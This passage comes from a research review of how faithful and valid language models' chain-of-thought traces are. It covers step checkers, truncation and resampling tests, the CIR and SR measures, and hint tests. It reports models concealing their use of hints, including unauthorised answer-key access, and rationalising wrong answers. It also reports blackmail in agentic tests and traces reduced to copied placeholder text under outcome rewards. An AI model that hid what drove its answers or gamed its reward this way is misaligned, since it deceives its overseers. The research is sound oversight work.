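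| All scrambled | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| Taken from another problem | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None | 24.7% | 17.7% |

Scrambling the first 10% of sentences, which affects about 21% of the tokens, left accuracy almost unchanged, although none of the model's traces passed the checker. The checker rejects the whole trace because its opening is scrambled, but that opening still contains the right names and numbers, and the rest of the trace can be ordinary working. Accuracy fell sharply as the scrambling spread.

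Training on traces from other problems did not help. On a set of mostly short problems with up to 15 operations, the model trained on these traces solved 82%, while a model trained to answer without a trace solved 88%.

The paper did not measure faithfulness, and it says that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model. It also warns against extrapolating directly from small models and synthetic problems to the most advanced systems. The models learned from examples, without reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how a reward for correct answers affects validity.

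### Validity after reinforcement learning

Valmeekam and colleagues tested the validity of written steps on mazes. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to write out a trace of a search by A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths, and then a plan. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. Each entry in the trace either adds a cell to the list or closes a cell, meaning that the search has picked it. The checker replays these operations and rejects the trace if, for example, the search enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent, or closes a cell that was never on the list. It also rejects the trace if the search leads to a different plan from the one the model gives.

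The researchers then applied GRPO to two models, one already trained on mazes without loops and the other on mazes with randomly placed walls, which can contain loops. The table shows each model's results on the type of maze it was trained on.

| Model | Correct plans before | Correct plans after | Valid traces among correct plans before | Valid traces among correct plans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
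| Mazes without loops | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Randomly placed walls | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |

The second model's plans became far more accurate, but its traces were valid much less often. Multiplying the two figures shows that the share of all mazes with both a correct plan and a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39%, so the drop in validity did not come only from newly solved mazes. The model also lost some valid traces that it would have written before.

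The difference between the two models may come from how often their correct plans had invalid traces at the start. Nearly all the first model's correct plans already had valid traces, so the reward had few invalid ones to reinforce. Almost one in five of the second model's correct plans had an invalid trace, and those rollouts earned the same reward as correct plans with valid traces. The paper does not test this explanation.

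Swapped traces also helped much more on mazes than in iGSM. On mazes without loops, a model trained on other mazes' traces found correct plans 83.3% of the time, compared with 10.0% for a model trained without traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* suggests this is because harder iGSM problems need more sequential computation, whereas the maze tests mostly changed the layout within a grid of fixed size.

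Evidence from ordinary mathematics is more favourable but depends on weaker checks. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K and had GPT-4o look for errors in the traces. On problems that the model solved both before and after training, the share of error-free traces rose to as much as 96%. But GPT-4o's labels were only 57.8% accurate on human-labelled responses, so this is weak evidence. The researchers claim only that the steps became more locally coherent, not that whole arguments became valid. Wen and colleagues' stricter pass@k also showed an improvement, but it too relied mainly on a model to judge the traces.

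### Logic-based checkers for ordinary language

Reasoning models usually write in ordinary language, which a program has to translate before it can check the logic. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to translate premises and steps into first-order logic, a formal language with expressions such as "for all" and "there exists". A theorem prover then checked whether the premises proved each step, refuted it or did neither.

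The researchers compared the results with human labels on 600 sampled traces. They used macro F1, which weights the three labels equally, so a checker can't score well just by recognising the most common one. The logic-based checker averaged 94.3% and 91.2% on two datasets with simple, regular language, and 84.4% on FOLIO, which has more natural sentences. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, when prompted to judge the steps, averaged between 38% and 61%. However, the logic-based checker could not evaluate 31.9% of the FOLIO cases, mostly because of translation errors, compared with about 1% of cases in the other datasets.

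This method would need changes for Knights and Knaves. It tests each step against the original premises instead of the earlier steps, so it has the loophole described above. It also removes sentences with words such as "contradict" or "possible" before checking, which would probably delete the sentence in which Logic-RL's model made its mistake about William.

The checker in *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier steps to check later ones. A language model translates each step into a formula, and a solver called Z3 tests whether the formula follows from what the trace has established so far. If the formula neither follows from this nor contradicts it, the language model looks for a missing premise in the source text or common sense.

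In an example from VeriCoT, Charlie was born in 2005, and the trace states that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step then follows. The paper says the checker would report a contradiction if the trace had contained "at most 15" instead. But knowing that Charlie is at most 18 doesn't rule out "at most 15", so that step would be unsupported, not contradictory. A useful checker has to distinguish unsupported steps from contradictory ones.

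| Dataset | Traces that passed | Correct answers among those | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Feng and colleagues scored VeriCoT by final answers, so these figures do not give its error rate on individual steps. A trace with an invalid step and a correct final answer would count as a success if it passed the check. On ProofWriter, about 44% of the correct answers came with traces that failed the check, and it is unclear from the scores how many of those traces were actually invalid. The researchers also acknowledge that the language model can mistranslate a step or add an unfounded premise.

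Adding premises makes sense for tax law, where people leave a lot unsaid. On a logic puzzle, it could hide the fault, because a language model might supply the missing argument about William. For puzzles, it is safer to allow only the given rules and statements.

### Proofs in a formal language

A model can avoid the translation problem by writing its argument in a formal language from the start. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write logic proofs in a language simple enough to explain in a short prompt. Their checker overlooks small slips in notation and reports the first substantive error. On one proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%. Models that gave good answers elsewhere did not always write good proofs. For example, o4-mini had a reported score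 of 99.5% on the 2025 AIME but scored only 6% on one of the harder proof tasks.

Models also often wrote inferences that they correctly rejected when given them in isolation. A model that writes an invalid step may therefore be able to apply the rule to a single inference but fail to apply it in the middle of a long argument.

In 2026, AI systems also wrote proofs for proof assistants, which are programs that check formal mathematics and accept a derivation only if every inference follows from fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind, but they don't have to trust the model's account of how it found the proof. The proof can be sound even if the trace is full of invalid steps, so an accepted proof is very strong evidence that the model can produce a valid derivation, but not that the trace is valid.

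Someone training a model on logic puzzles can use the same arrangement by requiring a short formal derivation in the answer. Each line would make one claim and cite the statement and earlier lines it relies on. A small program could check the derivation without a language model, and the reward could depend on the result. The model could still find the solution by trial and error in its trace and write the derivation afterwards.

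## Testing whether the answer depends on the written steps

To find out whether a model had settled on its answer before it wrote the steps, an experimenter has to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes, because checking the steps can't show this. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed the basic interventions in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant model whose traces were mostly three to six sentences long. Other researchers have since adapted these interventions to models that write hundreds of sentences.

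### Cutting the trace short

In forced answering, the experimenter cuts the trace off partway and makes the model answer at once. Suppose a model writes this trace for the puzzle about Zoey and Oliver:

1. Suppose Zoey is a knight.
2. Then Oliver is a knave, so both halves of Oliver's statement are false.
3. That makes the whole statement true, which is impossible for a knave.
4. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

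After each step, the experimenter adds a phrase such as "The answer is" and records how the model completes it. If the model already gives both roles correctly after step 1, the later steps did not produce its answer, but if it can only guess until step 3, the later steps probably did.

Lanham and colleagues tried this on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured how often a shortened trace led to a different answer than the full trace did, averaged over the cut points. The table shows four of the sets, along with the same measure for traces with an inserted error.

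| Questions | Answer differs after cutting | Answer differs after an error | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (57 exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The written steps hardly affected the answers to easy science questions but often changed the answers to algebra problems. On LogiQA, the steps changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, so an answer can depend on steps that don't help.

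How much the answer depended on the trace also varied with model size. On seven of the eight sets, writing a trace changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, larger models depended less on their traces, and models of any size depended less on them when the sums were easier. This is probably because a trace makes less difference when the model can answer without one.

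Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *The Reliance Hypothesis*. They gave four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters the same exam questions in eight languages, then replaced one word in each trace with its opposite. On questions that test knowledge, this shifted the probability of the model's answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language with far less text to learn from. Mathematics and logic questions, which a model has to work out in any language, did not show this pattern. The Yoruba figures are less reliable because only 35% of the responses were usable.

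A result on logic puzzles of one size may not hold at another. A model might solve three-person puzzles without its written steps but still need them for eight-person puzzles, so the experimenter should test each size separately.

Forced answering can also miss an answer that the model has already computed but doesn't give when interrupted. "Reading the computation inside the model" compares forced answering with probes, which look for the answer in the activations.

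### Inserting an error or rewording the trace

An experimenter can also change a step and let the model continue from there. In the trace above, step 3 might become "That makes the whole statement false, as expected from a knave." A model that relies on this step should accept the supposition and answer that Zoey is a knight and Oliver is a knave.

In one example from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of an invented population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model originally multiplied these figures and got 7.2%. When the researchers had another model change the 24% in the first model's written reasoning to 20%, the first model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. At least 80% of the altered sentences contained a plausible mistake, so some of the alterations may not have introduced errors.

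Paraphrasing a trace tests whether its exact wording matters. It would matter if the model wrote in a private code like the one Levy and colleagues describe. Lanham and colleagues had a second model reword the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, then had the first model finish the trace. Accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence against a hidden code in that model.

Paraphrases can change more than the wording, though. Resck and colleagues found that their paraphrases altered the traces substantially and changed the answer twice as often as their one-word errors did, so they treated paraphrasing as a way of damaging the trace.

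The most extreme intervention removes all of the trace's content. Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with rows of dots and, like Wei and colleagues before them, found no gain in accuracy over answering directly. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the trace with just three dots and counts the original as faithful if the answer changes, although this tests the trace's causal importance rather than its faithfulness.

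### Deleting or resampling a sentence

To find out which sentence matters, the experimenter can delete one and have the model continue from that point, many times over. In Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, the model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. For each sentence in 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems, they sampled 100 continuations with the sentence kept and 100 from just before it. From the second group they used only those in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place. The importance of sentence S is

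D_KL( answers without S ‖ answers with S )

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose that there are only two possible answers. If 90% of continuations give the original answer with S in place, and 50% do without it, the importance is

0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.51

Resampling gave different results from forced answering. When the researchers forced an answer after every sentence, calculations seemed to matter most, because the answer became available once the model had done them. With resampling, the most important sentences were those in which the model made a plan or went back over an earlier step. A sentence such as "Start with Oliver's statement" can determine all the steps that follow, but forcing an answer straight after it would show little change because it gives no one's role.

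Resampling takes a lot of compute. The average solution had 144 sentences, so resampling every sentence could require more than 14,000 continuations for a single trace.

Deletion also fails if the model writes the missing sentence again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore count how many times they have to remove a sentence before its content stays out of the trace. They call this number the sentence's resilience. They then measure the effect on the answer using only continuations in which the content never comes back. In tests where models could use blackmail, planning sentences were hard to remove, but removing them completely had a relatively large effect. Ordinary resampling had made all kinds of sentences look about equally important.

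The same study found that artificial edits can understate the effect of a trace. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other traces changed the rate of blackmail only slightly. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The model often ignored or quickly overrode inserted text that did not fit what it had been writing.

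### Two measures for a whole trace

The most relevant experiments for someone training a model on puzzles come from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They turned forced answering into a single score, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). For a trace of T tokens, let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer when it has seen the question and only the first k tokens of the trace. Then

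CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the measure in *Thought Anchors*. It is the mean of the two distributions' Kullback–Leibler divergences from their average. Each distribution has two outcomes, the model's final answer and anything else. JS is zero when p_k equals p_T, and with natural logarithms it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

The table works through two invented traces with four cut points each.

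| Share of trace kept | Trace A: probability | Trace A: JS | Trace B: probability | Trace B: JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.88 | 0.0005 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average (CIR) | | 0.18 | | 0.0001 |

In trace A, something between the halfway and three-quarter points made the answer likely. In trace B, the model could have answered almost as well at the first cut.

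Yu and colleagues give the usual explanation for a CIR near zero, which is that the model decided on its answer before it started writing. But the CIR is an average, so it can also be near zero when the probability rises early in the trace. For example, a model might solve a puzzle in the first tenth of its trace and spend the rest checking the result. If the probability is 0.1 for that first tenth and 0.9 afterwards, the CIR is only 0.04, even though the opening steps produced the answer. It is therefore worth plotting p_k as well as reporting the average.

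Their second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace contains enough information for someone else to reach an answer. The researchers delete any explicit statement of the answer from the trace t, which leaves t′. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then follows t′ twice, once with the question q and once without it. If ŷ is the answer it gives,

SR = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

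Suppose a trace consists of "Consider each statement and rule out the contradictions." Given the puzzle and this trace, GPT-4o-mini might work out who is a knave, but the trace alone doesn't contain the information needed to do so. The two answers differ, so the trace scores 0.

A high score is weaker evidence than a low one, because a trace that skips steps or contains mistakes can still score high if it points to the same answer both times. Taken literally, the formula also gives a score of 1 when the second model finds no answer either time, so anyone reusing it should count that case as a failure. On Knights and Knaves, it would be important to delete each character's role as well as the final list. Otherwise, the second model could copy them.

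### What an outcome reward did on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 tasks from *Reasoning Gym*, one task at a time. They used 20,000 examples per task, eight rollouts per problem and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. The tasks included small sudokus, number puzzles, matrix operations and geometry, but not Knights and Knaves.

During training, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Traces that were vague at the start usually stayed vague. The correlation between values before and after training was 0.62 for SR and 0.40 for CIR. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

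The traces may have mattered so little because the model didn't need them. To check, the researchers trained a second copy on each task to answer directly, with no trace. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the copy without traces did as well or slightly better, by 5.3 points on average. On tasks where at least one of the measures ended high, the copy with traces scored 18 points higher. This comparison is stronger evidence than either score alone because it doesn't depend on interrupting the model or editing its text.

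On a task that required a series of matrix operations, accuracy rose while the trace shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices. On futoshiki, a grid puzzle with "greater than" signs between cells, Llama-3.2-3B's trace shrank even further, and by the end of training it was only the phrase "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions. The models in Logic-RL had done almost the same thing until Xie and colleagues tightened the format rules.

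An outcome reward does not always have this effect. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Qwen2.5-7B also ended with higher SR on more of the puzzle tasks than the smaller models did. The trace seems to become important when the model can't learn the task without it. This may well be true of larger Knights and Knaves puzzles, but confirming it would require the same comparison with a copy of the model trained to answer directly.

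### Two ways to make the steps matter

Yu and colleagues then took eight tasks on which both measures had ended close to zero, including mini-sudoku and futoshiki. Before reinforcement learning, they gave the model some worked examples that OpenAI's o3-mini had written as if teaching a student. The model learned to reproduce only the reasoning in these examples, not the answers.

| Examples before reinforcement learning | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
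|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Even two examples raised accuracy a lot. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. The examples evidently showed the model a way of solving the tasks that it rarely produced without them, which fits the earlier sections' results on warm-up training.

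The other remedy needs no examples. The researchers added one of the two measures to the usual reward:

reward = outcome + α · SR, or reward = outcome + β · CIR

With α and β set to 1, training on either measure generally raised the other as well, and final accuracy stayed about the same. To save computation, the researchers calculated CIR at ten cut points instead of at every token. The traces included more concrete steps and calculations, but their language became less varied. On tasks the model could hardly solve initially, the extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy.

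A model can exploit these rewards too. It could raise SR by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also scored the traces with any restatement of the question removed, and SR still improved. CIR favours traces that reach the answer late. Suppose one trace keeps the probability at 0.1 until its last tenth and another raises it to 0.9 after its first tenth. The late one scores about 0.33 and the early one 0.04, even though the early one may be a quick solution followed by a careful check. The rise in concrete steps suggests that the model did more than delay its answer, but a developer who trains on CIR should judge the result with a different test.

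Neither reward checks whether the steps are correct. For a logic puzzle, the developer can add the kind of step checker described in the previous section.

### When the model just reads the last line

Forced answering interrupts a model while it is still working. Many other studies give the model a finished solution, corrupt part of it and ask for the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that these corruption tests can misidentify which steps the answer depends on.

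Worked solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia corrupted the last third of these solutions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell by 76 points, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. After Garcia removed the answer line and kept the rest of the solution, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The 76-point drop is therefore not good evidence that the crucial reasoning happens near the end.

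Another experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately, with 300 problems per condition. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

The answer line mattered far more than the steps. When the line was wrong, correct steps helped, but usually not enough to overcome it.

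Larger models were better at resisting a wrong answer line after correct steps:

| Model | Correct when the line was right | Correct when the line was wrong | Repeated the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% | 30% |
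| Qwen2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% |

The comparison across model sizes is rough because some models saw a more forceful wrong conclusion than others. With a milder version, Qwen2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer 59% of the time instead of 100%. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a header before the question, the same model repeated it only 2% of the time, so the line's influence comes from its position at the end.

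Qwen2.5-3B still needed its steps to find the answer when it wrote its own solutions. Garcia had it solve 200 problems and forced it to answer at several points before it finished. It was right 1.5% of the time before any steps, 2% after one, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% at the end. Once a finished solution stated an answer, the model usually repeated it, which is reasonable because the last line of a solution normally gives the result.

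Garcia recommends three precautions for anyone who corrupts finished traces:

- Check that the model does much better with the trace than with the question alone.
- Record where the trace states the answer, and repeat the test with that statement removed.
- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately.

The second precaution is harder to follow with Knights and Knaves traces. "Zoey is a knave" is both an intermediate conclusion and half of the answer, so removing every statement of the answer would remove much of the reasoning. It is easier to corrupt a step before the first conclusion about anyone's role and let the model continue from there.

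### When the model repairs the damage

Letting the model continue creates the opposite problem, because it may correct the error. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) measured how often this happens in open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They interrupted correct traces at five points and made one of seven changes, including a wrong step, an invented fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of everything so far. Each model then continued its own trace eight times. The problems included 326 logic tasks, such as working out the order of seven objects or tracking them as they are swapped.

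Most models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts on nearly all problems. The smallest model recovered least well, and recovery was worse after early changes than after late ones. In one example, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine. The model's next sentence rejected the rule and returned to the correct equation.

A model that gives the same answer after a wrong step is introduced may still have used the trace. It may have read the error, rejected it and worked out the step again. The length of the trace can help distinguish this from ignoring the trace. For most of the models, a wrong step made the trace about 9% to 32% longer, so it had some effect even when the answer stayed the same. Irrelevant text lengthened the trace more, by 53% to 665%.

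The models are probably less robust than these results suggest, because the researchers kept only problems that every model had already solved. On such problems, a model can often succeed by starting again. In one test, the researchers had models finish traces that other models had begun. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% to 99% of problems whichever model had written the opening, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered on only 65% to 68%, even with QwQ-32B's opening. The finishing model's ability evidently mattered more than the text it was given.

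Paraphrasing, which was supposed to be harmless, caused the most consistent drop in accuracy on mathematics, though irrelevant insertions did more damage on the logic tasks. The paraphrases had lost phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". About 15% of sentences in ordinary traces expressed doubt, compared with 8% in what the models wrote after a paraphrase. Several models also stopped much sooner. Lanham and colleagues' older model had shown no such effect, but its short traces probably contained little self-checking to lose. A drop after paraphrasing can therefore come from a change in how the model writes, even if the original text contained no hidden code.

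Adding "Wait" after the change helped recovery on the logic tasks, though usually by less than 4 points. But when the researchers had inserted the start of an unrelated trace, it helped by 7 to 21 points, depending on the position.

### Tracing the flow of information

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* tries to avoid the side effects of editing text by measuring what the answer draws on inside the model. Let P be the prompt, C the trace and A the answer. The paper looks for three properties:

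- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, so this means that little uncertainty about the answer remains for someone who has read the trace.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero. I is mutual information, so this means that the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer once the trace is known.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

Completeness expresses the same idea as Yu and colleagues' SR, and necessity the same idea as CIR. The difference is in the measurement. One version prevents the network from drawing on the prompt when it produces the answer, and compares the resulting probabilities with the normal ones:

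D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

A large value suggests that the model takes something directly from the prompt. Blocking the trace instead measures how necessary the trace is. Another version changes nothing and uses gradients to calculate how sensitive the answer is to each token. The trace's share of the total sensitivity then measures its necessity, and the prompt's share shows how far the model bypasses the trace.

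To compare the versions, the researchers used two models that differ in how often they admit to following a hint in the prompt (the next section covers such tests). The gradient measures ranked the two models as expected, but blocking the trace ranked them in the reverse order. Blocking the prompt became unreliable when the model was almost certain of its answer, which is common after reinforcement learning. These results are a reason for caution about the blocking methods, although two models are a small sample. Admitting to a hint is also different from depending on the trace, so the expected ranking may not be the right standard for necessity.

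The paper also uses these ideas in training. One method keeps the rollouts and rewards of reinforcement learning unchanged but stops the answer from drawing on the prompt while the algorithm computes each update, so training can't strengthen a direct route from question to answer. This and three related methods generally made models with 1 to 12 billion parameters rely more on their traces. Unlike Yu and colleagues' SR reward, these methods don't need a second model to judge the text.

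### Whether a reader can tell which steps matter

All these tests take computing power, and it would be much cheaper to read the trace and pick out the important steps. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, examined how well that works. They defined the importance of a step as its advantage:

advantage = P(same final answer, after the step) − P(same final answer, before the step)

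They estimated each probability from 50 continuations and called a step consequential if it very probably shifted the probability by more than 10 percentage points. When Qwen3-1.7B solved mathematics problems without its extended thinking mode, only 1.8% of steps met this criterion.

It can be hard to tell from reading a trace which sentences affect the answer. In one trace, two sentences both read like ordinary self-checking. In the first, the model suspected an error in how it had set up the problem and decided to check again, which had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. In the second, it suspected an error in the coordinates of point A, which raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

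The readers in this study were language models. The best of them did better than chance but far worse than repeated measurement would allow. The researchers then trained other models to find consequential steps. When the solution was wrong, 55% to 60% of the steps that these models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the ceiling set by measurement noise. When the solution was correct, only 8% to 16% were, against a ceiling of 72%. A serious mistake seems easier to recognise than the step that made a correct solution possible.

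Du and colleagues acknowledge that advantage can miss necessary steps when they are predictable. After "Suppose Zoey is a knight", a competent model will almost always write that Oliver is a knave. The proof needs that step, but writing it does not change the likely outcome, so its advantage is close to zero. A reader who marks it as important correctly sees its role in the proof but overestimates its effect on the outcome.

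The same applies to whole traces. With thinking mode on, the share of responses that were already likely to end correctly at the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But their continuations let the model write out the rest of its reasoning, so a high chance of success at the start may mean only that the model reliably solves the problem when it can write. Forcing the model to answer at the first step would show whether it could already answer without writing out the rest.

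## Testing whether the trace omits what drove the answer

An answer can depend both on the written steps and on something they never mention. In the earlier example, a model copied the solution from an answer key in its prompt and then wrote a sound proof without mentioning the key. Cutting or corrupting the proof might change the answer, but it wouldn't reveal that the model had used the key. Researchers therefore introduce an influence themselves, so they know what a complete trace would include.

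### How a hint test works

The tester asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint pointing to an option it did not choose. A typical hint is that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the tester checks whether the trace mentions that influence. The faithfulness rate is the share of such switches where the trace mentions it.

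Suppose a model answers 200 two-person Knights and Knaves puzzles, each with four possible role assignments. The tester then gives it each puzzle again with a hint.

| What the model does after the hint | Puzzles |
|---|---|
| Keeps its answer | 120 |
| Switches to the hinted answer | 60 |
| Switches to one of the other two answers | 20 |

If the trace mentions the hint in 20 of the 60 switches, the raw rate is 33%. But models sometimes change their answers when someone simply asks again. The hint can't easily explain the 20 switches to other answers, which come to about 10 for each alternative. About 10 of the 60 switches to the hinted answer were therefore probably chance too, which leaves 50 that the hint caused. The corrected rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. In general,

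corrected rate = m / (s − c / (n − 2))

where s is the number of switches to the hinted answer, m is how many of those have a trace that mentions the hint, c is the number of switches to other answers, and n is the number of possible answers.

The correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the possible answers, which is often wrong. If the hint is correct, the model must have got the puzzle wrong the first time, and a second attempt is more likely to reach the right answer than any particular wrong one. On an eight-person puzzle, the formula divides c by 254, so it corrects almost nothing, although real mistakes probably cluster around answers with one or two wrong roles. It is safer to ask the question several times without the hint and count how often the model gives the hinted answer.

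The tester also has to decide what counts as a mention. A model might solve the problem on its own and bring up the professor only when checking its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* therefore uses a language model as the judge instead of searching for keywords.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known hint test in April 2025. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a professor's opinion or fake metadata that contained the answer. Others suggested wrongdoing. In one, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use that answer.

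When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged it in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. For the group of prompts that included the unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

The team expected reinforcement learning to improve faithfulness, because a model that relies more on its trace might also put more of its reasoning there. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and programming problems with an outcome reward. The faithfulness rate at first rose in relative terms by 63% on MMLU, the set of exam questions, and by 41% on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, even with much more training.

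In another experiment, training rewarded models for giving wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hint in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. So if a puzzle generator accidentally leaves the solution in the prompt, the traces may not show it, and a developer should check the prompts directly.

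### Newer open models and stricter judges

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, with six types of hint, all pointing to an answer marked as wrong. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. For example, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B both have 32 billion parameters but scored 81.0% and 56.3%.

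Young scored the same responses with a second method, which first searched for telltale phrases and then sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
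| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most on the professor's opinion. The phrase search accepts any trace that mentions the opinion, while the Claude judge had to decide whether the answer depended on it. A trace that mentions the opinion and then gives its own argument for the same answer can therefore pass the phrase search but fail the judge's test.

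Young writes that the model ranking is stable across the two methods, but the scores don't support this very well. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh according to Claude and first by the other method, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth. The rates also include no correction for chance switches, and such a correction would raise them.

Results for DeepSeek-R1 depend greatly on the details of the test. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used cues such as a professor's opinion. Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave the model 445 logic puzzles.

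| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Share of traces that mention the hint |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, average of all hints | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, average of the five text hints | 74.8% |
| Cornish and Rogers, strong harmful hint | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers, helpful hints | under 2% |

Young attributes the difference from Anthropic's result to more explicit hints, a broader standard for what counts as a mention, and possible updates to the model. The two logic-puzzle figures may differ simply because a harmful hint conflicts with the model's reasoning, which gives the model something to comment on. A helpful hint agrees with that reasoning, and the model might have reached the same answer without it.

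Young also counted keywords and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the final responses shown to users. Young describes this gap as suppression, but it could also be brevity, since nobody asked the models to list their influences. Either way, the hint's absence from a final response doesn't show that the trace left it out.

### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

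A sceptic could object that planted hints are artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for omissions without using them. They asked models pairs of questions in separate conversations, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where one answer should be yes and the other no.

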